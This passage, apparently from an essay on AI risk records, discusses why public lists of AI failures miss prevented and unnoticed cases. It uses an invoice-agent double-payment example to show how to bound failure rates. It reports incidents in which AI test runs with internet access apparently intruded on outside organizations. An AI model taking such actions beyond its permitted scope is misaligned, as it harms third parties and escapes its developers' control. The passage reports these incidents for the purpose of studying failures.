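Some failures also leave no record because nobody notices them. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old test runs, which it did only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. A company that never ran such a search would have reported no incidents. The first incidents affected three organizations. Anthropic could initially reach two of them, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs and missed the fourth incident because the company had overlooked a set of runs that also had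 internet access. A later search of about 481 million records found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The public record leaves out prevented failures, which makes lists look less useful than they are. It also leaves out unnoticed failures. These may be especially common in unlisted conditions, where developers have set up no alarm, so their absence can make lists look more useful than they are. Public cases often involve a death, blocked city streets or a very large number of affected users. Investigators would probably not examine a failure in a small company's invoice software.

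Developers could keep a better record by counting every time a listed condition occurs in use, whether or not anything goes wrong. The invoice company could record every late bank confirmation and whether the agent paid once or twice. If the agent handled 2,000 late confirmations without a double payment, the company could be 95% confident that the failure rate in similar cases was below about 1 in 670. It could also record every wrong payment and check whether the cause was already on the list that morning.
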